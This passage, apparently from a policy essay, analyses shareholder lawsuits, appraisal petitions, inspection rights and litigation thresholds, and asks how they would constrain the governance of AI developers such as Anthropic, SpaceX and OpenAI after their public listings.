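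In federal court the exchange took a new form, in which the company publishes some extra facts, the shareholder drops the suit as moot, and the company pays the shareholder's lawyer a mootness fee. Most federal judges never review the payment because there is no class settlement. *Mootness Fees* (Cain, Fisch and colleagues, 2019) found that lawyers collected such a fee in at least 63% of the cases over deals completed in 2018. By January 2019, no suit filed in 2018 had led to a judgment or a settlement. The share of sued deals that faced a federal suit rose from 20% in 2015 to 77% according to the article's abstract, or 92% according to its text. The law firms with the best record of winning money for shareholders weren't filing these suits.

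Some state judges also continued to approve disclosure-only settlements. In 2017 a New York appeals court approved one over Verizon's $130 billion purchase of Vodafone's stake in Verizon Wireless, with a $2 million fee for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The lower-court judge had called the added disclosures "unnecessary surplusage".

Delaware's ruling moved the suits elsewhere, but it also seems to have made them cheaper to settle. Median mootness fees were $265,000 for deals completed in 2017. By 2024 they were typically near $75,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fees Pushing $100,000 Fuel Doomed M&A Lawsuits Lawyers Call Easy* (2024). That year a federal judge refused any fee to shareholders who had sued over Shell's purchase of Volta, an electric-vehicle charging company, because the extra facts were already public. Lawyers in a suit over Magellan Health asked a Delaware judge for more than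 $1 million and got $75,000. Lawyers keep filing because a complaint takes little work and can be reused against the next company.

In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago added another check. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), it held that when such a suit ends, the judge must record whether each side's lawyers had a proper purpose and a legal basis for what they filed. Lawyers may find ways round this too. Bloomberg Law's *Individual Merger Suits Replacing Class Action in Strategy Shift* describes shareholders suing only in their own names, which avoids some of the scrutiny that class suits attract. The article includes one suggested remedy, a law requiring shareholders to own a minimum number of shares before filing.

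It is unclear whether the ruling left shareholders better off. Talley and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Being True to Trulia*, use a model to show that it could help or hurt them, and they found no discernible gain in the data. The ruling doesn't seem to have stopped strong claims. According to Insurance Journal's *M&A Settlements in Delaware Chancery Court Have Increased Substantially* (2025), the consultancy Cornerstone Research counted five money settlements of merger suits in that court in 2019, worth $110.1 million, and 21 in 2024, worth $618.3 million. The average rose from about $22 million to $29 million. These increases could mean that lawyers put more effort into good cases once the easy fees had gone. They could equally mean that there were more mergers, or worse ones, in earlier years, since money settlements often come years after the deal.

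### Asking a judge to price the shares

Shareholders who think a takeover price is too low have another remedy, called appraisal. They refuse the buyer's money and ask a judge to decide what their shares were worth. If the buyer pays $20 a share and the judge decides on $25, they get $25 plus interest, but if the judge decides on $18, they get only $18. The merger normally closes without waiting for the judge's decision, although the contract can let the buyer withdraw if too many shareholders seek appraisal.

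Hedge funds made a business of appraisal petitions, buying shares after a takeover was announced in order to petition. Boone, Broughman and Macias (2017) estimated that a takeover was about five times as likely to face an appraisal challenge as it had been a decade earlier. Korsmo and Myers's *Appraisal Arbitrage and the Future of Public Company M&A* (2015) found that the funds chose well, with petitions clustered in takeovers that paid a low premium. *Reforming the Delaware Appraisal Statute to Address Appraisal Arbitrage*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2016), reached a similar result. Petitions also clustered in deals with a likely conflict of interest, such as a controlling owner buying out the minority.

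Critics replied that the funds filed petitions to collect the interest. Delaware law added five percentage points to an official rate, in years when safe investments paid almost nothing. A fund with $100 million of shares in a case that lasted two years would collect more than $10 million in interest even if the judge decided that the buyer had paid the right price. Cain and colleagues report that Jiang's team, in another study, attributed part of the surge in petitions to the interest rate. On Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, the reviewer of Korsmo and Myers's article was persuaded that neither interest nor hold-up explained the rise.

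Both sides could be partly right. The interest rate was the same in every takeover, so interest can explain why there were so many petitions but not why they clustered in cheap or conflicted deals. Yet a fund that wanted only the interest would have chosen the same deals, because the judge was least likely to set a value below the price in those. Whatever the funds' motives, the threat of a petition fell mostly on companies whose deals deserved scrutiny.

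In 2016 Delaware's legislature excluded small claims by requiring petitioners together to hold at least $1 million or 1% of the company's stock. It also let companies pay early to stop interest from accruing. Shareholders filed 77 appraisal petitions that year, up from 51 in 2015, and Cain and colleagues concluded that the changes appeared to have had no effect, although one year was too short to tell. Petitions later fell to seven in 2021 and rose to 20 in 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *Appraisal Litigation in Delaware*.

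The more likely cause is a change in how judges decided value. From about 2016 they increasingly accepted the takeover price as fair if the company had run a proper sale, which left a fund little to win. A $1 million threshold does little to deter a hedge fund. But the interest reform, the threshold and the new approach to value arrived so close together that nobody can confidently separate their effects.

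Even the evidence that petitions have merit is indirect, because researchers can see a deal's premium and conflicts of interest but not what the shares were really worth. Boone and colleagues also note that earlier studies looked only at which deals petitioners chose. Those studies miss any acquirer that initially offered more to avoid a petition, which would be the most important form of discipline. Korsmo and Myers, in *Reforming Modern Appraisal Litigation*, found signs of merit in later petitions too, even as companies and their advisers lobbied to restrict the remedy to people who already held shares on a date chosen by the board, which would have shut out many funds that buy after a deal is announced.

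### Laws that made derivative suits harder

Merger suits and appraisal show who sues, but not how companies would behave if outsiders couldn't sue. To study that, economists have used changes in state law. Before bringing a derivative suit, a shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue on the company's behalf, unless asking would be pointless because the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Universal demand laws remove that exception. If the board refuses, the shareholder can still go to court but has to show that the refusal was improper.

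Twenty-three states passed such laws between 1989 and 2005. Researchers compare how companies incorporated in those states changed after the laws passed with how companies incorporated elsewhere changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if the laws had not changed.

Ian Appel, in *Governance by Litigation*, found that companies covered by the laws adopted more provisions that protect managers from shareholders, which suggests that the threat of derivative suits had been restraining managers. But Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies spent more on research after the laws passed and produced more patents in fields that were new to them. Their patents were also more valuable and drew more citations. Chu and Zhao (2015), in *The Dark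 Side of Shareholder Litigation*, found that companies made better acquisitions. Nguyen, Phan and Lee found that companies' market value rose, according to the National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?*.

These results are compatible. Managers who worry less about lawsuits might protect themselves more and also fund riskier research, so a company could be better off overall even as its insiders became less accountable.

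However, the laws may not have made suits any rarer. In *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues assembled derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no meaningful effect on their frequency. Suits in the adopting states were rare both before and after the laws. They also found no reliable effect on pay, accounting or governance. The results changed with small adjustments to the statistical model, and several of the supposed effects had begun before the laws passed. Toynbee (2021), one of the four co-authors, points out that not every state enforced the requirement, and that more than twenty papers rely on these laws as a natural experiment.

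This is the most serious objection to both Appel's and Lin's findings, because a law that didn't reduce the threat of suits can't show what the threat does. It doesn't quite refute them, since data that start in 1996 miss the earliest laws, and moderate changes in rare events are hard to detect. Managers might also have felt safer even if their real risk stayed the same, although Donelson and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour and found none that held up. Still, these laws don't prove that shareholder suits either discipline managers or stifle innovation.

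In the same data, derivative suits that don't follow an accounting scandal mostly concern excessive pay, bad acquisitions and deals with insiders, the same conflicts that arise at a company run by its founder. Except for the acquisitions, few of these involve a closing date that a suit could threaten.

### Lawsuits over building in California

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents who consider the study inadequate can sue to have the approval set aside. Many people besides shareholders can use this right, and it protects the public interest, so it more closely matches the mission of a public benefit corporation.

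*In the Name of the Environment* (Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera, 2016) analysed all the suits filed under the act over three years. Of these, 21% targeted homes, 17% public services and infrastructure, and 15% agencies' plans and regulations. Hernandez, a land-use lawyer at Holland & Knight, said in an interview quoted by Planetizen that the plaintiffs are mainly neighbours who oppose building, along with competitors and labour unions who want something other than environmental protection. A union might, for example, drop its objection in return for a promise to employ its members, which would benefit only the union.

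Hernandez (2023) estimates that just filing a suit delays a project by 18 to 24 months, and Holland & Knight (2023) claims that opponents can block one for four or five years at little cost and no risk to themselves. Lenders and investors won't fund a project while a suit is pending, so it can stall even if no judge orders a halt.

The Rose Foundation, which supports environmental causes, disputes that any of this matters much for housing. Its *CEQA by the Numbers* (2023) concludes that suits affect a small fraction of projects and that most suits do not involve housing. The Hoover Institution's *What is CEQA?* quotes the foundation's latest estimate that 1.9% of projects that needed an environmental review document between 2013 and 2021 drew lawsuits. An earlier study, quoted in Colorado Boulevard's *California Environmental Quality Act Rarely Impedes New Projects*, counted about 195 suits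 a year since 2002, with no upward trend.

These figures imply a modest average delay. If 1.9% of projects each lose two years, the average project loses about two weeks, and even at five years each the average is only about five weeks. But the average greatly understates the delay for large urban housing projects if suits fall mainly on them, as Holland & Knight maintains. A count of suits also omits builders who gave a union what it wanted before anyone filed, and those who never proposed a project. The Hoover Institution calls the number of blocked projects uncertain.

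The evidence for side agreements is weaker than the evidence for delay. Researchers can see who sued and over what, but they have to infer the motive, and private settlements leave little trace. Holland & Knight (2015) has asked for rules that would make plaintiffs more transparent, which suggests it can't always tell who is behind a suit. Elkind, who studies climate and land-use policy, calls the firm's studies slanted and regrets how little other research exists. CP&DR's *Why Dueling CEQA Studies Talk Past Each Other* (2023) finds that each side's results match its outlook. In June 2025 California's legislature exempted much new housing within existing cities from CEQA, so legislators evidently thought the delay was real.

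### How much of this applies to AI developers

Small shareholders could bring either an appraisal petition or a disclosure suit over the same takeover. Petitioners were selective about which deals they challenged, while those who sued over disclosure were not. The main difference was how each made money. A hedge fund seeking appraisal had to tie up millions of dollars for years, and its profit depended partly on what a judge thought the shares were worth. A lawyer with a disclosure complaint had spent little and collected a fee whether or not the complaint had any merit. The rights to sue that seem to have targeted bad deals made challengers risk their own money and let the deals go ahead.

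The size of the payments depended more on delay than on the number of suits. Shareholders sued over nearly every merger and got modest fees, because judges let the mergers close. Californians sue over few projects, but a suit can deter lenders, which gives the challenger much more bargaining power.

An AI developer that is raising money is more like the Californian builder. When Anthropic listed, it had large bills due within a year, and investors in an offering that size could be as nervous as a builder's lenders. A $75,000 mootness fee would be trivial to such a company. A 1% chance that a suit would cause a $200 million delay has an expected cost of $2 million, so the threat to a financing could be expensive even if judges hardly ever stopped one.

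The merger evidence also suggests that when one way of suing is restricted, lawyers bring weak claims another way. Lawyers left Delaware for courts where no judge examined their fees. A bylaw at an AI developer could similarly shift weak claims into federal disclosure suits if it restricts derivative suits but leaves disclosure claims open. A rule requiring a judge to approve every payment to a challenger would be harder to avoid, as long as it covered suits dropped as moot as well as formal settlements.

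Ownership thresholds have less support. Delaware's $1 million appraisal threshold is almost no guide to SpaceX's 3% threshold, which would require a $30 billion stake at a company worth $1 trillion. A threshold that high would deter nearly everyone, whatever the merits of their claims.

Appraisal itself would help in only some disputes. A takeover between two companies with the same controller, like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, is the kind of deal that attracted petitions. But appraisal only compensates shareholders for a low price, so it would not help a donor whose gift went to the wrong purpose, or users of a model that its developer released too early.

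The studies of derivative suits may understate how much those suits matter at AI developers. They average over thousands of public companies, most of which have no controlling shareholder, so investors unhappy with the board can vote against it or support a takeover. At SpaceX, neither can succeed without Musk's agreement, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways to challenge a deal that benefits him. None of these studies measures what happens when a company with a controlling shareholder makes suing harder.

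## Shareholders' rights to sue and to inspect the books

Shareholders who distrust the insiders at SpaceX or Anthropic can't vote them out. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers (Jarvis 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). Shareholders can sell, put up with it, or sue. A suit's chances depend on which state's law governs the company. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware companies, and SpaceX is a Texas one. Both states rewrote their rules in 2025 to protect directors, and SpaceX has used the Texas rules to block most suits.

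The shareholder in the earlier example owns 0.1% of an AI developer and suspects that it rents overpriced space from its chief executive's data centre business. Before a judge rules on the contract, she has to find evidence, get past the board, survive a motion to dismiss and pay for discovery, and she can fail at any of these steps.

### Inspecting the records

Judges dismiss complaints that contain only suspicions, so a shareholder needs documents before she sues. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation code lets any shareholder, even the owner of one share, demand records for a proper purpose, meaning one related to her interest as a shareholder. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if she has some credible basis for suspecting it. A rival that bought a few shares to learn how a developer trains its models would not have a proper purpose.

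In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which narrowed the range of company records a shareholder can inspect. She can normally get the charter and bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received before making decisions, recent financial statements, and the questionnaires in which directors describe their ties to the company. To get emails or text messages, she must show a compelling need and produce clear and convincing evidence that she can't do without them. If the company kept no minutes, a judge can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent.

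Those records would probably be enough for the data centre contract, because the minutes and slides would show whether any director compared prices. They would be much less useful for a complaint about safety. If engineers emailed the chief executive that a new model had failed a test, and he released it without telling the board, the board's files would not mention the warning. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026). A shareholder could ask for that committee's minutes, but they would show only what reached the committee.

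Texas is stricter. A shareholder there must have held shares for six months or own 5% of the company, so people who bought SpaceX shares in the June listing could not inspect its records before December 2026. Since 2025 Texas has also excluded most emails and text messages from inspection, and a listed company can refuse records to a shareholder who is already suing it.

The right to inspect records is almost useless for hold-up, because an inspection doesn't stop a share sale or a product launch. It can still discipline directors, who have a reason to get a second quote if they expect outsiders to read the minutes. They also have a reason to write shorter minutes, and SB 21 strengthens that reason by making minutes the main record a shareholder can inspect.

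### Getting past the board

Delaware does not require a shareholder to ask the board to sue first if at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Judges consider whether each director gained personally from the deal, would probably be liable for it, or depends on someone who gained or would be liable.

Even if an Anthropic shareholder showed that three directors depended on the founders, she would still have to show that at least one of the four directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not impartially decide whether the company should sue. The trust therefore has the side effect of making judges more likely to leave that decision to the board. That is reasonable if the trust's directors investigate her complaint, but if they never do, their independence mainly protects the founders.

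At SpaceX, where Musk can replace the whole board, a Delaware judge might well doubt the directors' independence. Texas, however, has a universal demand law, which requires the shareholder to write to the board and normally wait about three months before suing. If independent directors then investigate in good faith and conclude that a suit would not serve the company, the judge must dismiss it.

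Both states also require a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the events in dispute took place. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, so people who first bought shares in the listing cannot sue on SpaceX's behalf over the price it paid for xAI. A merger can also end earlier shareholders' right to sue. Investors in xAI lost their xAI shares in the purchase and, as a rule, their standing to sue its management on xAI's behalf, and those claims passed to a company that Musk controls.

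Timing also protects the founders' votes at Anthropic. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that the company's first draft prospectus contained no founder share and that a later draft added it as Class F stock. Anthropic issued the stock immediately before the offering, so public buyers acquired their shares after the arrangement was in place. Cloudflare's founders tried to add similar control seven years after their company went public and now face a suit in Delaware. A shareholder has also challenged a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Legal 500 advises founders to settle control before selling the first public share. That is sound advice for founders, but it means that outsiders have their best chance to challenge a control structure when they know the least about it.

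### Deals with the people in control

Delaware judges traditionally examined a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder under a test called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Few defendants can do that without a trial, so they had reason to settle even weak suits. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller could avoid the test only by winning approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders.

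SB 21 followed what Cleary Gottlieb's *A Sea Change In Shareholder Litigation, or More Of The Same* (2026) calls a number of controversial rulings. It created safe harbours, which are conditions that protect a deal from challenge. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors now protects a controller's deal, provided that the directors know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. A vote of the disinterested shareholders also protects the deal. The controller needs both only when buying out the other shareholders and taking the company private.

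A listed company's directors are also strongly presumed to be disinterested if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules. Being nominated by the controller doesn't by itself count against them. The Standard reports that Anthropic uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that handles board nominations. A founder can therefore influence the choice of some directors who may later review founders' deals.

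A similar safe harbour covers contracts with executives. Suppose the chief executive discloses that he owns the data centre business, and the directors approve a rent of $300 million a year without asking anyone else for a price. The shareholder would have to show that the directors' failure to ask was gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. If she can't, the court will dismiss her suit before she can see any of the company's emails.

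SB 21 keeps some discipline in place, because insiders still have to put the deal before someone with no stake in it. Its effect on deterrence depends on how well it separates good claims from bad. In the earlier example without delay, a strong claim settled for $60 million and a weak one for $5 million. If safe harbours ended 90% of weak suits and half of strong ones, the average costs would fall to $0.5 million for a weak claim and $30 million for a strong one. Honest companies would save $4.5 million each, while the extra cost of a breach would drop from $55 million to $29.5 million. Nobody has yet measured the real proportions. Diligent committees would also prevent some bad deals, so the lost deterrence would matter less.

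### Discovery, settlement and trial

A shareholder whose suit survives a motion to dismiss can demand emails and question directors under oath. The board may respond by forming a special litigation committee of directors with no part in the dispute, who investigate and can ask the judge to end the case. Most suits that aren't ended this way settle.

Directors rarely have to pay damages for carelessness alone. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from such damages, and listed companies nearly always do, so a plaintiff has to prove disloyalty or bad faith. Making no effort to monitor the company's most serious risks is one kind of bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had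 no regular way of hearing about food safety.

A similar suit followed the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. The directors probably learned little from the payment, since insurers covered it, but the new director could affect later decisions.

Cases like these are the clearest way for an ordinary shareholder to bring a claim against a developer's directors over a safety failure, but they are hard to win. If a board has a safety committee that meets and takes minutes, a plaintiff can't easily claim that nobody was monitoring, and must instead show that the directors knew about a serious problem and ignored it. Both suits also came after people had died. If shareholders could sue only after an AI model had caused a disaster, the threat of a suit would deter directors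 only to the extent that they expected to be caught.

### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's purpose

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance profit against wider interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026) gives the purpose they must weigh as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Section 367 of Delaware's code, plaintiffs suing over this duty must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national stock exchange, plaintiffs need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock.

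SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*, a post on a software company's blog, gives the threshold as 2% or $2 million. At Anthropic's size, it matters a great deal that the threshold is the lesser of the two. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the $83 offer price, 2% of the outstanding shares was worth about $22 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, which also counts shares that options and other rights could create, 2% would have been $30 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 245 million shares, worth $20 billion, and would probably have fallen just short of a 2% threshold on his own.

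Once the shares were trading, $2 million worth was enough to meet the threshold. That is about 24,000 shares, or 0.0002% of those outstanding, and a thousand people holding $2,000 each could meet it together. The threshold fell by a factor of about 11,000 with no change in the law.

Voting rights don't affect this count, because section 367 refers only to ownership. Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to its strategic business partners, normally carry none, but their holders can still sue. Amazon and Google each had enough stock to meet the 2% test before the listing. They also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they have other ways to press a complaint. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The trust's Class T share, the founders' Class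 F share and the employees' Class E shares carry special votes but no claim on profits.

Delaware sets no minimum stake for a derivative suit that doesn't concern the balancing duty, such as one over an overpriced contract, so a single $83 share is enough.

Shareholders can thus now easily sue over the balancing duty, but it is still hard for them to win. Under section 365, directors meet the duty if they were informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. Suppose Anthropic's board reads a careful report on a model's risks and then releases the model two months earlier than its safety staff advised. Many people might think that was wrong, but it would be hard to argue that no sensible person would approve it. A shareholder who thought the board had wasted money by waiting too long would face the same test.

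Section 365 also provides that owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A 5% rise in the share price after a release would add about $1 billion to Dario Amodei's holding, but a judge would not consider him conflicted for that reason alone. This rule makes sense for ordinary businesses, where paying directors in shares is meant to align their interests with those of other owners. At an AI developer, the worry is that insiders will move too fast because speed makes their shares more valuable, and the rule prevents a judge from treating the most obvious evidence of that motive as enough to show a conflict.

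Section 365 creates no duty that non-shareholders, including users and others harmed by the company's conduct, could enforce themselves. Even a successful shareholder would rarely collect damages, because a disinterested director's failure to balance competing interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who sue would mostly be asking a judge to order the board to change course.

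A shareholder could also seek an order stopping a decision just to extract concessions from the company, and $2 million is a small stake for a hedge fund. A fund could file a complaint the week before a financing and hope that nervous investors would press the company to settle. But judges don't usually halt a decision unless the plaintiff is likely to win, and section 365 makes that improbable. The duty may be most useful because it requires directors to be informed. A board that expects shareholders to ask for its papers has good reason to commission the safety report and read it before voting.

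### SpaceX's 3% threshold

In May 2025 Texas began allowing listed companies to set an ownership threshold of up to 3% for derivative suits, and SpaceX chose the maximum. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, which valued it at about $1.77 trillion, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. At that price a 3% stake is worth about $53 billion, so a buyer in the listing would have needed 71% of the shares on sale to reach the threshold.

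| Company and type of suit | Minimum stake | Value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary derivative suit | One share | $83 |
| Anthropic, suit over the balancing duty, before listing | 2% | About $22 billion |
| Anthropic, suit over the balancing duty, after listing | Lesser of 2% and $2 million | $2 million |
| SpaceX, derivative suit | 3% | About $53 billion |

A shareholder with 0.1% of SpaceX would own $1.77 billion of stock and would still need 30 times as much to reach the 3% required to sue. The few institutions that could hold 3% have little reason to sue. If a suit recovered $1 billion for SpaceX, a 3% holder's share would be $30 million. If the publicity lowered the share price by 0.1%, the holder would lose $53 million. Large fund managers also want good relations with the companies they invest in.

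A derivative suit over Southwest Airlines may determine whether the 3% threshold survives. A judge dismissed the suit, and the shareholder who brought it appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. On 30 September 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Texas Association of Business urged the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that Texas law properly blocks derivative suits by holders of less than 3% (Curley 2026, *Biz Groups Urge 5th Circ. To Back Texas Derivative-Suits Limit*). A ruling would influence disputes at SpaceX but might not settle them, because Texas courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Texas law.

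### Courts, arbitrators and class suits

If a company hides a problem in its prospectus and its share price falls when the truth comes out, the buyers have direct claims and usually sue as a class. The Securities Act of 1933 covers false statements in a prospectus, and both state and federal courts can hear claims under it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers fraud in later trading, and only federal courts can hear those claims.

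Companies have usually tried to get all such suits into federal court. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Cyan* (2018) that state courts can keep claims under the 1933 Act, which left companies facing duplicate suits in state and federal court. Many then adopted clauses requiring shareholders to bring these claims only in federal court, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), as The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) recounts.

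SpaceX instead sends nearly every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024 and whose judges the governor appoints for two-year terms. That court can't hear fraud claims under the 1934 Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, a shareholder with such a claim must wait for the court to say so in a final judgment that nobody can appeal before the claim goes to private arbitrators in Houston. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the drafters chose this route deliberately, because a bylaw sending fraud claims straight to arbitration would have drawn more attention.

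The bylaws also contain two class action waivers, one for the Texas court and one for arbitration. If a false statement cost 500,000 people $2,000 each, they would lose $1 billion in total, but none of them would bring a separate case that cost $100,000. SpaceX can still choose to combine their claims into a single proceeding. It warned in its prospectus that its dispute rules may raise shareholders' costs and discourage suits against the company and its directors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

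The waiver that covers prospectus claims looks more vulnerable than the one that covers trading fraud. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced class waivers inside arbitration agreements under the Federal Arbitration Act, but the prospectus waiver applies to suits in an ordinary court and can't rely on that statute in the same way. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that if courts uphold the waivers, they could affect investors more than arbitration itself does.

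Until recently, a company could hardly have listed its shares with a mandatory arbitration clause. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, announced that such a clause would no longer count against a company seeking clearance to sell shares. The SEC left open whether state law allows the clause, and Delaware and Texas differ on this. Delaware requires companies to let shareholders bring claims about directors' duties in its courts. Since 2025 it has also required that shareholders be able to bring other claims connected with the company's business, including federal securities claims, in at least one court in the state. Anthropic can choose among courts, but it would find it very difficult to copy SpaceX's arbitration system while it is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware also has no equivalent of the Texas law that lets companies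 set a 3% threshold.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect shareholders to challenge the framework in court and warn that it could leave SpaceX facing an impractical number of arbitrations. If 5,000 shareholders each filed a case that cost $50,000 to defend, SpaceX would spend $250 million before anyone proved a claim. A rule against class suits could then give shareholders with weak claims more bargaining power than before, although SpaceX's right to combine cases reduces this risk.

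A company's move from Delaware to Texas can also affect where shareholder suits are heard. In 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that three suits accusing Tesla and Musk of breaching their duties belong in Texas, and the investors have appealed, according to *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* (Corso, 2026).

### Shareholders of companies that haven't listed

OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no listed shares, so the $2 million alternative for listed companies doesn't apply. Only shareholders who own at least 2%, alone or together, can sue over its balancing duty. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, but they have less need to sue, because the Foundation can replace the directors and Microsoft has contracts with the company. An employee with $5 million of stock could sue over that duty only if enough other shareholders joined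 her to reach 2%.

She would also know much less than a public shareholder. Unlisted companies publish no prospectus or quarterly accounts, and startups often ask employees who receive shares to waive the right to inspect records. People who invest through a fund may have no inspection right, since the fund is the shareholder. Large investors can negotiate for regular reports, but those with the least bargaining power are left to rely on news coverage.

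Even a company planning to list its shares discloses little until late in the process. Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026, and as late as 6 September no public document contained its audited accounts, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and trading began 24 days later. Outsiders could not compare the successive drafts, and see that the founders' share was a late addition, until Anthropic had settled the terms.

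OpenAI has not published the terms on which it would sell shares to the public. If it listed as a Delaware company, anyone with $2 million of its stock could enforce its balancing duty, as is now the case at Anthropic, which stayed in Delaware. If it first moved to Texas, it could adopt a 3% threshold for derivative suits. Some investors would like to prevent that. Kyle Seeley, who oversees relations with companies for New York State's public pension fund, told Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware*, 2026) that avoiding Texas would address many of the concerns about the OpenAI and Anthropic listings.

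### Do thresholds stop the right suits?

Business groups and the legislators who wrote the Texas law have a reasonable complaint, because small shareholders sued over almost every large merger, whether or not the directors had misbehaved.

But a threshold for derivative suits would have stopped few of those cases, because most were direct claims, which a shareholder can bring however few shares she owns. Texas dealt with that problem separately in the same 2025 law, by barring judges from awarding fees to derivative plaintiffs' lawyers who win only extra disclosure. A fee rule like this removes the payment for useless suits without affecting useful ones, while an ownership threshold blocks both. If nobody can meet the threshold, the weak claim in the earlier example settles for nothing instead of $5 million, and so does the strong claim that would have cost the insiders' company $60 million.

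Derivative suits also give shareholders less leverage to extract concessions than the Texas law's supporters imply, since few such suits threaten a pending decision. A company facing a weak suit has to pay lawyers for a year or two, which is a nuisance for a company as large as SpaceX but doesn't threaten its plans.

Critics include Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, law professors who have long studied companies in which founders hold most of the votes but a small part of the shares. They worry that a controller with a small stake bears little of any loss he causes. At Anthropic, one co-founder with just under 2% of the shares would bear less than $20 million of a $1 billion loss. This concern applies less strongly to a founder who owns a large part of the company, because he would bear more of the loss.

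Several of the loudest critics also have money at stake. Deminor helps investors pursue claims, and the law firm Labaton brings them. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* compares the $3.7 billion that securities class settlements returned to investors in 2024 with the $345 million that SEC enforcement recovered. The gap suggests that regulators would not make up the difference if class suits disappeared. Investors did not necessarily gain $3.7 billion overall, though, because lawyers take a share and the company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders often compensate former ones.

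Defenders of SpaceX's rules can also reply that nobody had to buy the shares. SpaceX disclosed the terms, and investors who disliked them could have offered less. Legal 500 takes this view of founder control, calling the effect on the price part of the bargain. SpaceX's shares opened at $150, above the $135 offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but we can't tell from this whether investors considered the terms harmless, because we don't know what the shares would have fetched without them. Index funds also buy whatever their index contains. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and savers in funds that track the index would then own Anthropic's shares whether or not they like the company's charter.

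The bargain also leaves out everyone who doesn't own the developer's stock but might be harmed by its mistakes. Investors might accept weaker oversight of a company that releases models quickly if speed makes their shares worth more.

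## Vetoes held by investors and by mission trustees

Unlike a shareholder's suit, a consent right can block a decision without a judge's help. If an AI developer's charter bars any merger without one investor's agreement, that investor can stop a merger because it dislikes the buyer, even if the directors ran a careful sale and found an excellent price. Directors who think the refusal is improper have to go to court, and Delaware judges generally let the holder of a negotiated veto put its own interests first.

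Suppose the merger would be worth $500 million to the other owners but would cost the investor $60 million, because the buyer plans to cancel the investor's contract. The investor will accept anything above $60 million and the others will pay anything below $500 million, so equally skilled bargainers would settle at $280 million. Of that, $60 million covers the investor's loss and $220 million is payment for its consent. The price doesn't depend on the strength of a legal claim.

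That $220 million looks like hold-up, but the investor may have accepted fewer shares years earlier in return for the veto. Insiders who sold a veto have less reason to complain about it than a company has when an outsider sues it the week before a financing.

Whether a veto disciplines insiders depends on what its holder stands to lose. An investor would block a sale at half price to the chief executive's brother, since it would lose money along with the other shareholders. But the same investor might consent to the early release of an unsafe model if that raised the value of its shares. Mission trustees exist to block decisions of that sort. They are hard to buy off because they can't keep a payment for their consent, but they also lose nothing when they block a good decision.

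### Microsoft's consent to OpenAI's restructuring

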